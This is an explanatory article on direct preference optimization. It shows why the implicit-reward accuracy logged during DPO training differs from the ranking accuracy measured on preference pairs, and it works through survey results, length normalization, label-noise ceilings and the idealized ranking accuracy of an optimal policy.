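# Ranking accuracy of DPO-trained language models on their own preference pairs

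## Two ways to score a preference pair

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to the judgements, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high reward. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on the judgements, using a classification loss.

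A model's ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which it assigns a higher probability to the better response than to the worse one. Measurements since 2024 have mostly found it to be low after DPO, even on the pairs the model was trained on. The log of a DPO run usually reports a different figure, also called accuracy, that is much higher. The logged figure is calculated from four log-probabilities per pair, and ranking accuracy from two of those four.

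### Pairs, raters and rewards

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ ($w$ for winning, $l$ for losing). Rafailov and colleagues used several datasets, including Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues, which contain 170,000 conversations. Each conversation ends with two responses from a language model and a label showing which one a human preferred. Chen, Malladi and colleagues point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) that most datasets either rely on a single rater or release only the aggregate verdict, so a pair seldom shows how close the decision was.

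To get from such labels to a training objective one needs a model of how raters choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a rater preferring one response to another depends on the two rewards like this:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

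Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, which rises to 95% if the difference is 3. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

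### The log-probability of a response

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward, so everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

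The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy, which is the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. No token has a probability above one, so adding a token cannot raise the sum. A 60-token response with an average log-probability of −1.2 per token has a total of −72, or a probability of about 5 in 10³². The policy margin of a preference pair is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected response. If the margin is negative, the policy assigns a higher probability to the rejected response.

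DPO also uses a reference model, a frozen copy of the model that training starts from. That model has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning on good responses. The reference model's margin on each pair is called the reference margin.

The reference model comes from RLHF, which maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ (beta) times the policy's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Without this penalty, the policy can drift into text that the reward model scores inaccurately, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. A larger $\beta$ keeps the best policy closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization.

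### The DPO loss and its regrouping

The RLHF objective has an optimal policy that one can write down exactly as a reweighting of the reference model, and Rafailov and colleagues read that formula backwards. Given any policy, the reward for which it would be optimal is $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term is the same for both responses, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry model. What remains is the implicit reward. It measures how much more likely the policy makes a response than the reference model does, on a log scale, times beta. Substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model and asking for the policy that makes the observed labels most probable gives the DPO loss:

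$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\big]$$

Here $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, and the average is over the pairs in the dataset.

There is no longer an explicit penalty term. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the constraint enters only through the reference model, which is in the denominator of each implicit reward.

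The formula compares each response with its own starting point and then compares the two changes. Each implicit reward contains two log-probabilities, and the resulting four terms can also go in another order, with the policy's terms together and the reference model's terms together:

$$\beta\Big[\underbrace{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}_{\text{policy margin}} \;-\; \underbrace{\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big)}_{\text{reference margin}}\Big]$$

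The implicit-reward margin inside the loss is beta times (policy margin minus reference margin). The code that Rafailov and colleagues published computes it this way from the two models' log-ratios. Chen and colleagues also separate the policy and reference terms, but they write the reference term with the opposite sign.

When training starts, the policy is normally a copy of the reference model. The implicit-reward margin is then zero on every pair, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693, regardless of how many pairs the copy ranks correctly.

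### Where the two accuracies part

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs whose policy margin is positive or zero. Implicit-reward accuracy, which DPO training code usually logs, is the share of pairs whose implicit-reward margin is positive. Because beta is positive, it doesn't affect the sign of this margin, which is positive exactly when the policy margin exceeds the reference margin. Both accuracies therefore compare the policy margin with a threshold, which is zero for ranking accuracy and the reference margin for that pair for implicit-reward accuracy.

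A hypothetical pair shows how much the two scores can differ. The chosen response has 60 tokens, the rejected response has 40, and beta is 0.1.

| | Chosen response | Rejected response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −78 | −58 | −20 |
| Log-probability, policy after training | −72 | −60 | −12 |
| Implicit reward | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

Training has made the chosen response more likely and the rejected response less likely, and the loss on the pair has dropped from 0.693 to 0.371. The implicit-reward margin is 0.1 × (−12 + 20) = 0.8, which is positive, so the pair is logged as correct. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this margin corresponds to a 69% probability that a rater prefers the chosen response. Yet the policy margin is still −12, so the policy still ranks the pair in the wrong order. The rejected response is $e^{12}$ (about 163,000) times as likely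 as the chosen one, down from $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times before training.

The reverse can also happen. With a reference margin of +20 and a policy margin of +12, the implicit-reward margin is −0.8, so the log records an error even though the policy still assigns the chosen response a much higher probability. But if the reference margin is zero or positive and the loss on the pair is below $\log 2$, the policy must rank the pair correctly. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this with a loss of at most 0.6. They present it as a sanity check and note that the condition on the reference model is unlikely to hold across a whole dataset.

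Which score is more useful depends on the purpose. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because users get text sampled from the policy, not from the ratio of policy to reference model. But DPO's theory identifies the implicit reward with a reward, so someone who wants to use the trained model to judge other responses would have reason to score them with it. Implicit-reward accuracy measures how often training has shifted probability toward the preferred response relative to the rejected one, while ranking accuracy measures how often the trained model gives the preferred response the higher probability.

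### Length

Margins of −20 are small compared with those in real data. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues print several HH pairs with the log-ratios of their reference model, a version of Pythia 2.8B (an open model with 2.8 billion parameters). In one pair, a user who has been asking about VPN services says he will look up reviews. The chosen response is about 150 words of further advice on comparing VPNs, and the rejected response is "You're welcome." The reference margin is about −458. Much of that must come from the difference in length, since a model would have to be almost certain of every word to make 150 words as likely as two. The appendix also lists reference margins as high as +676, but the rejected responses printed there are only about a sentence long, which seems too short to explain such values. The negative margins are therefore probably a better guide to real data.

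Chosen responses tend to be the longer ones, according to earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite, so length pulls ranking accuracy down. The usual correction is length normalization, which replaces the sum of the token log-probabilities by their average:

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In the invented pair, the policy gives the chosen response −72/60 = −1.2 per token and the rejected response −60/40 = −1.5. The chosen response scores higher on this measure, so the pair counts as correctly ranked, even though the same policy misranks it by total log-probability.

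Chen and colleagues doubt that length-normalized ranking accuracy means much in practice, because a language model does not generate text according to its length-normalized likelihood. Sampling token by token produces each response with its ordinary, unnormalized probability, and they remark that it is currently unclear how to sample from the normalized version. They report both accuracies. The objection is fair, but the length-normalized order does matter when a system generates several candidates and picks one by its average log-probability. *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022) describes the normalized score as an essential heuristic in beam search (a procedure that keeps several candidate texts as it generates and returns the best) and in sampling, because models tend to underestimate the likelihood of longer sentences.

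### Win rate

Most developers use the win rate, rather than either accuracy, to check whether DPO has improved a model. The win rate is how often a judge prefers the model's own responses to a baseline's. Rafailov and colleagues had their models summarize Reddit posts and asked GPT-4 to compare each summary with a human-written one. DPO won about 61% of the comparisons at its best setting, against 57% for PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. For dialogue, the baseline was the chosen response in the test set.

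A win rate depends on the judge and the judge's instructions as well as on the model. In a head-to-head test between DPO and PPO summaries, human raters preferred DPO's 58% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figure was 54% when the prompt asked for a precise and concise summary, and 47% when it asked only which summary covered the important points better. Rafailov and colleagues had noticed that the simpler prompt led GPT-4 to choose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and they used the concise prompt for their main results. With that prompt, GPT-4's choices matched those of individual humans on 67% of the DPO comparisons, about as often as the humans agreed with one another (65%).

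Both accuracies avoid these complications because they involve no generation. To compute them, one runs two fixed texts written by someone else through the models and adds up log-probabilities. Researchers call this off-policy measurement, and they call a measurement on the model's own output, such as the win rate, on-policy. The drawback of off-policy measurement is that the fixed texts may have little to do with what the model produces. In the invented pair, the likelier response has a log-probability of −60, or odds of roughly one in 10²⁶, so the policy will almost certainly never produce it. The order of the pair can matter for users only to the extent that whatever changed the probabilities of these two texts also changed those of the many other texts the policy might actually write.

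### Why people expected a high ranking accuracy

Part of the expectation comes from the DPO paper. In the introduction, Rafailov and colleagues write that the update "increases the relative log probability of preferred to dispreferred responses". They later describe the gradient of the loss as raising the likelihood of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one. Each pair is weighted by $\sigma$ of the negative implicit-reward margin, which is large when the implicit rewards are in the wrong order.

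All of this describes the direction of change, not the result. The weight also depends on how the implicit rewards compare, not on which response is more likely. In the invented pair, it falls from an initial 0.5 to 0.31, so the pair's effect on the policy has weakened by more than a third while the rejected response is still 163,000 times as likely as the chosen one. The direction holds only for the gap between the two responses. Chen and colleagues cite several works in which DPO lowered the likelihood of both chosen and rejected responses.

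The expectation also had a history in methods whose designers did set out to rank by likelihood. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues began from the observation that a model's probabilities often fail to order its own outputs by quality. Their remedy, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), continues training with a loss that in its simplest form is

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)\big)$$

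where $y_+$ is the better of two candidates, $y_-$ the worse, and $\delta$ a margin that the developer sets. In the 2022 work "better" meant closer to a target text. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, carried the method over to human preferences. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, sets out the resulting loss as this ranking term plus an ordinary fine-tuning term that keeps the model from straying.

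In *RRHF*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) aimed to make the model give larger probabilities to better responses. Their ranking loss uses length-normalized log-probabilities and no margin, so it reaches zero once every better response has an average log-probability at least as high as that of every worse one. They then used the trained model as a reward model and measured how often it scored the good response above the bad one, which is the same as length-normalized ranking accuracy.

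Neither ranking loss includes a reference margin. On the invented pair, with $\delta = 1$, the SLiC ranking loss would be 13 and would stay above zero until the policy margin reached +1. The RRHF ranking loss would already be zero, because the chosen response has the higher average. The DPO loss is 0.371, and it has no threshold at the point where the chosen response becomes more likely than the rejected one.

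Removing the reference model would not necessarily improve DPO. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a baseline that raises the likelihood of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones, with no reference model or weighting. On the summarization task, it produced strings of the word "when" repeated dozens of times, which they attributed to lowering likelihoods without any constraint.

Chen and colleagues, who brought ranking accuracy into the discussion of DPO, say they use it to study how preference learning works, not to measure model quality. They chose it partly because so many methods aimed to improve it. They also claim that DPO directly optimizes ranking accuracy, which seems too strong because the loss depends on the policy margin minus the reference margin, not on the policy margin alone. But they are right to be cautious about quality because, as they observe, training a strong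 classifier on the preference data could maximize ranking accuracy and still produce a model that might write poor text.

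## Fourteen open models on six preference datasets

Most preference-tuned models rank fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets, where guessing would get 50%, according to a survey that Chen and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024. They randomly sampled 1,000 examples from each of six datasets, using the test split where one existed, and computed the likelihood that each model assigns to each response.

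Chen and colleagues write of 16 models, but their tables list 14. Seven are pretrained only, ranging from GPT-2 (2019) to Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Three (Tulu 2, Vicuna 1.5 and Zephyr SFT) have had only supervised fine-tuning. Of the four preference-tuned models, only two were trained with DPO (Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B). The other two, Llama 2 Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, were trained with RLHF. All 14 were released by 2024 and are in the 7-billion-parameter class or smaller, so the results apply to small open models of that time.

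The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy, in percent, among the 14 models on each dataset, measured first by total log-probability and then by average log-probability per token.

| Dataset | What decides which response is better | Total | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH (helpful part), test split | A crowdworker's choice | 45.5–46.7 | 49.5–52.9 |
| Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), test split | Reddit: the later response, if it has more upvotes | 23.1–24.8 | 40.6–45.3 |
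| AlpacaFarm, validation split | Votes of several human raters, ties left out | 39.1–42.1 | 49.8–55.6 |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | Synthetic pairs of model responses | 65.9–79.6 | 56.6–95.1 |
| StackExchange | Upvotes and accepted answers; the whole order must match | 12.7–22.6 | 28.3–33.2 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's ratings; the whole order of four must match | 1.2–1.8 | 2.1–3.5 |

The last two rows use a different kind of score from the others, and "below 60%" means little for them.

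### The two DPO models and their starting points

To tell how DPO affected a model with a low score, one has to compare that score with the model's score before DPO. The survey includes the earlier score for both Zephyr-7B-DPO, which started from Zephyr-7B-SFT, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, which started from Tulu-2-7B.

| Dataset and score | Zephyr SFT | Zephyr DPO | Tulu 2 | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
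| HH test, total | 46.2 | 46.5 | 46.7 | 46.1 |
| HH test, per token | 49.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 51.4 |
| SHP test, total | 23.5 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| SHP test, per token | 43.9 | 42.5 | 44.4 | 45.3 |
| AlpacaFarm, total | 41.5 | 42.1 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| AlpacaFarm, per token | 54.5 | 54.3 | 53.2 | 53.4 |

Accuracy rises after DPO in six of the twelve before-and-after comparisons, falls in five and stays the same in one. The largest change in either direction is 1.4 points, a net difference of 14 pairs in a sample of 1,000. An accuracy near 50% on a sample this size has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The error on a difference between two models is usually smaller if both score the same pairs, but a 1.4-point change could still easily be due to chance. These net figures also don't show how many pairs DPO reversed, since 100 reversals in each direction would leave accuracy unchanged.

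RLHF did not change accuracy much on HH either. By total log-probability, Llama 2 scores 46.3% on the test pairs and Llama 2 Chat 46.2%, while Gemma scores 46.5% before RLHF and 46.7% after. Mistral 7B, a pretrained model with no tuning, has the highest per-token score on those pairs, 52.9%. Zephyr SFT descends from Mistral 7B, and after two rounds of tuning Zephyr scores two points lower than Mistral 7B on this measure.

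Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned several pretrained models on the chosen responses alone and saw no significant rise in ranking accuracy. This did not surprise them, because such training gives the model no information about how the chosen response compares with the rejected one. DPO does provide that information, so the small changes in the table are harder to explain.

### Where untuned models already score high

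Scores are low on every dataset except Synthetic Instruct GPT-J. Without any tuning, Llama 2 ranks 93.6% of that dataset's pairs correctly by average log-probability per token, and even GPT-2 ranks 81.5% correctly. DPO raised Zephyr's accuracy from 94.3% to 95.1% and Tulu 2's from 94.3% to 94.4%. Because models score this high before preference tuning, a high score afterward is not evidence that the tuning worked.

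The dataset's name suggests that GPT-J, an older open model, wrote some of the responses. If a weak model wrote most of the rejected ones, fluency alone would separate the pairs, and any competent language model can recognize fluent text. This is a guess, but it fits the scores, which rise with model quality from 81.5% for GPT-2 to 88.0% and 90.3% for the two Pythia models and about 92 to 94% for the pretrained 7B models. On the HH test pairs, the pretrained models' per-token scores rise in roughly the same order, but only by three points, from 49.9% for GPT-2 to 52.9% for Mistral 7B.

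Gemma-7B-IT's low per-token accuracy is hard to explain. It scores 56.6%, against 93.1% for Gemma 7B, although the two score almost the same by total log-probability (76.5% and 76.9%). This drop is by far the largest change in the survey between a model and its tuned version, but it involves an RLHF model and one dataset, so it has little bearing on DPO.

### Scores below a coin toss

On HH, SHP and AlpacaFarm, all 14 models score below 50% when responses are ranked by total log-probability. This is more likely an effect of response length than a sign that reversing the rankings would improve the models.

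Let $a_w$ and $a_l$ be the average surprisal per token (the negative log-probability) of the chosen and rejected responses. The policy finds the chosen response at least as likely only if

$$|y_w|\, a_w \;\le\; |y_l|\, a_l$$

If the chosen response is 25% longer than the rejected one, its tokens must be 20% less surprising on average for the model to rate the two equally likely. Two answers to the same question often differ that much in length, but they probably differ by 20% in average surprisal much less often when both are fluent and on topic.

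The accuracies suggest that total log-probability mostly favors the shorter response. By this measure, GPT-2 ranks 46.0% of the HH test pairs correctly, Llama 2 Chat 46.2% and Zephyr DPO 46.5%. All 14 models fall within 1.2 points of one another on HH and within 1.7 points on SHP, although they differ greatly in what they know. A rule that always picked the shorter response would give every model the same accuracy, and the unnormalized results come close to that. If the rule held exactly, the chosen response would be the shorter one in about 46% of the HH pairs and a quarter of the SHP pairs. This is an inference from the accuracies, not a count of tokens, but it would also explain why DPO barely changes the unnormalized results, since training cannot change the length of a fixed response.

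Normalizing by length raises ranking accuracy by about 5 points on HH, 12 on AlpacaFarm and 20 on SHP. This brings accuracy on HH and AlpacaFarm to roughly 50 to 55%, about the same as chance or slightly better.

SHP remains odd even after the correction. Per-token scores are between 41 and 45% on its test split and between 56 and 60% on its training split. GPT-2 shows the same jump, from 40.6% to 56.9%, even though it is years older than the dataset, so the two samples must differ in some way other than whether the models had seen the pairs. A 16-point gap for the same model is a good reason to compare models only on the same pairs, and not to read much into differences between datasets.

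### Putting four responses in order

UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, each from a different language model, ranked by GPT-4's ratings. Chen and colleagues counted an example as correct only if the model's likelihoods reproduced the whole ranking. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so random guessing would have an accuracy of about 4.2%, and all 14 models score below that.

This score is a very poor measure of accuracy on pairs. Four responses make six pairs, and an order with two neighbours swapped has five of the six right but still scores zero. Zephyr DPO's per-token score of 3.5%, the highest on this dataset, only implies that it puts at most 84% of all pairs in the right order.

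People find four-way comparisons hard as well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) summarizes work by Ziegler and colleagues in which researchers agreed with one another on a four-way comparison about 60% of the time, and with their paid labelers only 38% or 46% of the time. Chance agreement was 25%. Those raters only had to pick one option out of four, which is a less strict test than matching a full order.

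Ties may add to the problem. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, notes that GPT-4 frequently gave the chosen and rejected responses in UltraFeedback identical scores. Tied responses are either put in an arbitrary order or left tied, in which case no strict ranking can match them. If the scoring code left them tied, every model would score below 4.2%, which might be why even the per-token scores are lower than guessing would produce.

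Chen and colleagues also scored StackExchange by exact match, but its questions have different numbers of answers. A random ranking would match exactly 50% of the time with two answers, 17% with three and 4% with four, so a score of 32% could be good or bad depending on how many questions have each number of answers.

### Which pairs the models had trained on

Many of the models have no documented training data, and Chen and colleagues say they do not know which of the datasets, if any, the models had already been trained on. The developers of the two DPO models, however, are generally understood to have used a version of UltraFeedback reduced to two responses per prompt for the DPO stage. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) explains that in the binarized dataset, the chosen response is the one with the highest overall score, and the rejected response is picked at random from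 the other three.

Each prompt therefore contributes one of its six possible pairs. The training data doesn't include the order of the three lower-rated responses, but the four-way score depends on it. A DPO model that ranked every training pair correctly and otherwise ordered the responses at random would score 8.3%, because half of the 24 possible orders put the chosen response above the rejected one, and only one of those 12 is fully correct. A model that ordered all four responses at random would score 4.2%, so going from guessing to perfect ranking accuracy on the training pairs would raise the four-way score by only about four points.

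With DPO, Zephyr rose from 2.7% to 3.5% per token, or eight more examples in a thousand, and Tulu 2 fell from 2.9% to 2.7%. Either change could be due to chance.

The survey therefore gives no pairwise score for the only dataset on which the two DPO models had demonstrably relevant training. The other datasets test whether a model trained on GPT-4's verdicts also gives higher likelihood to the responses that crowdworkers or Reddit users preferred. A model could fail at that even if it had learned its own data perfectly. The evidence that DPO leaves its own training pairs misranked comes from separate experiments, in which Chen and colleagues trained models on HH and followed the same pairs throughout training.

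### A 2026 measurement on UltraFeedback pairs

In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 200,000 ordinary dialogues, then ran DPO for one epoch on UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 pairs. (This is not the team behind RRHF.) The trained model gave the chosen response the higher total likelihood in 55.9% of held-out pairs.

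They ran DPO with a beta of 0.01, a tenth of the original default, which lets the optimal policy depart much further from the reference model. Even so, the result is under 60%, like most of those in the 2024 survey. It is above 50% without a correction for length, unlike the HH and AlpacaFarm scores, so length may matter less in these pairs.

Yuan and colleagues tested two changes to the loss. Adding a small fine-tuning term on the chosen response raised the accuracy to 56.3%. Their own method, HyPO, raised it to 60.4%. HyPO replaces negative reference margins with zero, so the loss depends only on the policy margin when the reference model misranks a pair. About 40% of the pairs were still in the wrong order with HyPO, but a gain of 4.5 points from a one-line change suggests that the way DPO uses the reference model accounts for some of the misranking.

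They also computed the reference margin on every UltraFeedback training pair for three versions of Llama-3-8B: the pretrained model, the fine-tuned one, and one further trained with SimPO, a method that compares per-token averages without a reference model. The SimPO version had the fewest negative margins, but they still made up about 45% of the pairs, so it ranked only about 55% correctly by total likelihood. It had presumably trained on these same pairs. SimPO's objective normalizes for length and this measurement does not, so the model may rank some of the negative-margin pairs correctly by SimPO's own measure.

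The newer measurement uses Llama-3-8B, a model from 2024. It extends the survey to a better-documented training run, but not to models of the size or quality that companies deploy in 2026.

### How much accuracy the labels allow

Some of the labels are wrong, or at least another rater would have reversed them, so no model could reach 100% on held-out pairs. Judging whether 51% is poor requires knowing what a good score would be.

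The published agreement figure for HH is 63%. It comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), who collected the dataset at Anthropic and compared their own choices with their crowdworkers' on about 320 test examples. They called the agreement poor compared with similar projects. One likely reason is that they selected crowdworkers by spot-checking the quality of their writing and conversations with the model, rather than by checking whether their choices matched anyone else's. They did leave out comparisons where the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference available, which should have removed some of the closest calls.

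Other projects report higher agreement. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, labelers who had passed a screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and held-out labelers agreed 77.3% of the time. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 61.65% of pairs when asked for one overall preference, but on 69.00% when asked about helpfulness alone. Chen and colleagues used the helpful part of HH, so 69.00% is the closer comparison.

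There is also indirect evidence that HH is noisy. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) trained reward models on several datasets after randomly swapping a growing share of the labels. On HH, the models' predictions fell towards 50% faster than on most of the others, which may mean that its labels were noisier to begin with. HH also has many more pairs of similar responses.

The best possible ranking accuracy is higher than the 63% rate at which two people agree. Suppose that in every pair a randomly chosen rater prefers the more popular response with probability $p$. Two independent raters agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, while a perfect ranker, which always picks the more popular response, matches a single rater with probability $p$. If raters agree 63% of the time, then $p$, and therefore the best possible accuracy, is about 75%. The perfect ranker matches a rater more often than a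 second rater would because its own choices are not noisy.

Real pairs vary in difficulty, which lowers the highest accuracy a ranker can reach. At the other extreme, raters all agree on 26% of pairs and choose at random on the remaining 74%. Two raters would again agree 63% of the time, but a perfect ranker would also score only 63%. The maximum accuracy for HH should be somewhere between these two cases, assuming that the researchers and crowdworkers can be treated as two raters from the same population.

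Bai and colleagues' own results suggest an accuracy above the lower limit. On the same 320 examples, their preference models (separate models trained to predict the crowdworkers' choices) agreed with the crowdworkers more often than the researchers did. Bai and colleagues suspected that these examples were a poor sample, because the preference models were several points more accurate on the full test set. About 65 to 75% therefore seems a reasonable target for accuracy on held-out HH pairs.

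Zephyr DPO scores 50.9% on them per token. Noise in single labels pulls any score towards 50%, so the model's agreement with majority opinion could be slightly higher. It would be about 52% under the first assumption (every pair equally difficult) and about 53% under the second.

AlpacaFarm's labels should be cleaner than HH's, because several raters voted on its pairs and the scores above leave out ties. Yet the two DPO models score 54.3% and 53.4% per token on AlpacaFarm, only two or three points higher than on HH, which suggests that label noise isn't the main reason for low ranking accuracy.

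*When Data is the Algorithm* cites agreement of 59 to 68% between people and the UltraFeedback labels. This indicates how well the labels reflect human preferences, but it does not limit how well a model can predict them, because they come from GPT-4. The same study found that an independently trained reward model matched the labels on about 75% of the pairs, so the 55.9% that Yuan and colleagues measured after DPO is also well below what is possible.

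All these ceilings apply to held-out pairs. A model can in principle reach 100% on its own training pairs, because it can memorize a mistaken label as easily as a correct one.

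## What a perfectly optimized policy would score

Even with noiseless labels and perfect optimization, a DPO-trained policy can rank a pair in the wrong order. The optimal policy takes the reference model's margin on each pair and shifts it towards the chosen response, by an amount that depends on how many raters prefer that response. If the reference model strongly favors the rejected response, the shift may be too small to reverse the order. Chen and colleagues call the share of pairs that the optimal policy ranks correctly the idealized ranking accuracy. The alignment gap is how far a real model falls short of that accuracy.

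They put this gap at 19 to 59 percentage points for four preference-tuned models. The theorem behind the calculation is sound, but some of the published numbers don't seem to follow from it.

### The optimal policy margin

Suppose that a share $a$ of all raters prefers the chosen response, and that DPO sees the pair labeled both ways in those proportions. If $m$ is the implicit-reward margin, the average loss on the pair is

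$$-a\log\sigma(m)\;-\;(1-a)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The first term falls as $m$ grows and the second rises. The derivative of the sum is $\sigma(m) - a$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = a$. At that point the policy's implicit rewards predict exactly the share of raters who prefer the chosen response. Solving for $m$ gives $m = \log\frac{a}{1-a}$, the log-odds of the raters' preference.

The implicit-reward margin is also beta times (policy margin minus reference margin). Setting the two expressions equal gives

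$$\text{optimal policy margin} \;=\; \text{reference margin} \;+\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

This is Theorem 3.1 of Chen and colleagues, who write it as a ratio of probabilities and note that it also follows from earlier work. RLHF leads to the same formula because its optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. The margin on a pair therefore changes by the reward difference divided by $\beta$, and under the Bradley-Terry model the reward difference is the log-odds.

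The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy is flexible enough to reach the optimal margin on every pair.

### How large a majority has to be

The invented pair from earlier has a reference margin of −20, and beta is 0.1. If three in four raters prefer the chosen response, the log-odds are $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. Dividing by 0.1 gives a shift of 11 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). The optimal policy's margin is therefore −20 + 11 = −9, so it still ranks the pair in the wrong order.

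In that example, training had brought the policy margin to −12, which is the optimum if 69% of raters prefer the chosen response. A policy can therefore reach the DPO optimum for a pair and still misrank it badly.

The optimum ranks a pair correctly only if $a$ exceeds $\sigma(-\beta \times \text{reference margin})$. With a beta of 0.1, more than 73% of raters must prefer the chosen response if the reference margin is −10, 88% if it is −20, and 99.3% if it is −50. The HH pair about VPN services had a reference margin of about −458, so the optimum would misrank it if even one rater in 10¹⁹ disagreed. With a beta of 0.01, a 99% majority would be enough for that pair.

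Corollary 3.3 gives the idealized ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs for which the optimal policy margin is positive. This accuracy can only rise as beta falls, because the chosen response is by definition the majority's choice and a smaller beta shifts the optimal policy further from the reference model towards that response. As beta approaches zero, the accuracy approaches 100%. When beta is very large, the shift vanishes and the optimal policy ranks pairs as the reference model does.

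### Pairs with a single label

HH has one rater's preference per pair. Treating that preference as unanimous sets $a$ to 1 and makes the optimal margin infinite. Chen and colleagues warn against this, since a single vote is a poor estimate of $a$.

But DPO usually trains on single votes. The loss on a pair with one label is $-\log\sigma(m)$, which keeps falling as $m$ grows and has no minimum. A sufficiently flexible policy could keep lowering this loss until it ranked 100% of its training pairs correctly, whatever the value of beta. The idealized ranking accuracy describes a policy that has learned the true preference proportions, so it is not a ceiling on training accuracy. Real training presumably falls between learning those proportions and fitting every label, because a network that learns from thousands of similar pairs with conflicting labels will partly average them.

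Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. Chen and colleagues show that this loss is zero when the policy margin equals the reference margin plus $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ plays the role of beta. This target is finite even when a pair has only one label. A policy with zero IPO loss therefore misranks every pair whose reference margin is below $-1/(2\tau)$.

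### The AlpacaFarm calculation

To get the share of raters behind each label, Chen and colleagues used the AlpacaFarm validation split, which has four votes per pair. Without ties, every pair is either 3–1 or 4–0. A 4–0 vote would mean dividing by zero, so they added 0.001 to the share for the rejected response, which makes the odds about 1,000 to 1. They did not know the beta behind many closed models, so they tried five values. The formula gives these shifts, in nats:

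| Vote | Beta 0.01 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 1 | Beta 5 | Beta 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–1 | 110 | 11 | 1.1 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 4–0 | 691 | 69 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 0.69 |

For each model they reported the minimum, median and maximum idealized accuracy over the five betas, in percent:

| Model | Total: observed | Total: idealized | Per token: observed | Per token: idealized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42 | 90 / 99 / 100 | 54 | 86 / 98 / 100 |
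| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42 | 91 / 99 / 100 | 53 | 87 / 97 / 100 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40 | 67 / 93 / 100 | 54 | 73 / 73 / 97 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 40 | 91 / 99 / 100 | 53 | 87 / 97 / 100 |

The gap between the observed accuracy and the median ranges from 19 points, for Gemma's per-token score, to 59 points, for Llama 2 Chat's total score. Idealized accuracy rises as beta falls, so the median should be the result at a beta of 1, ten times the default that Rafailov and colleagues used for DPO.

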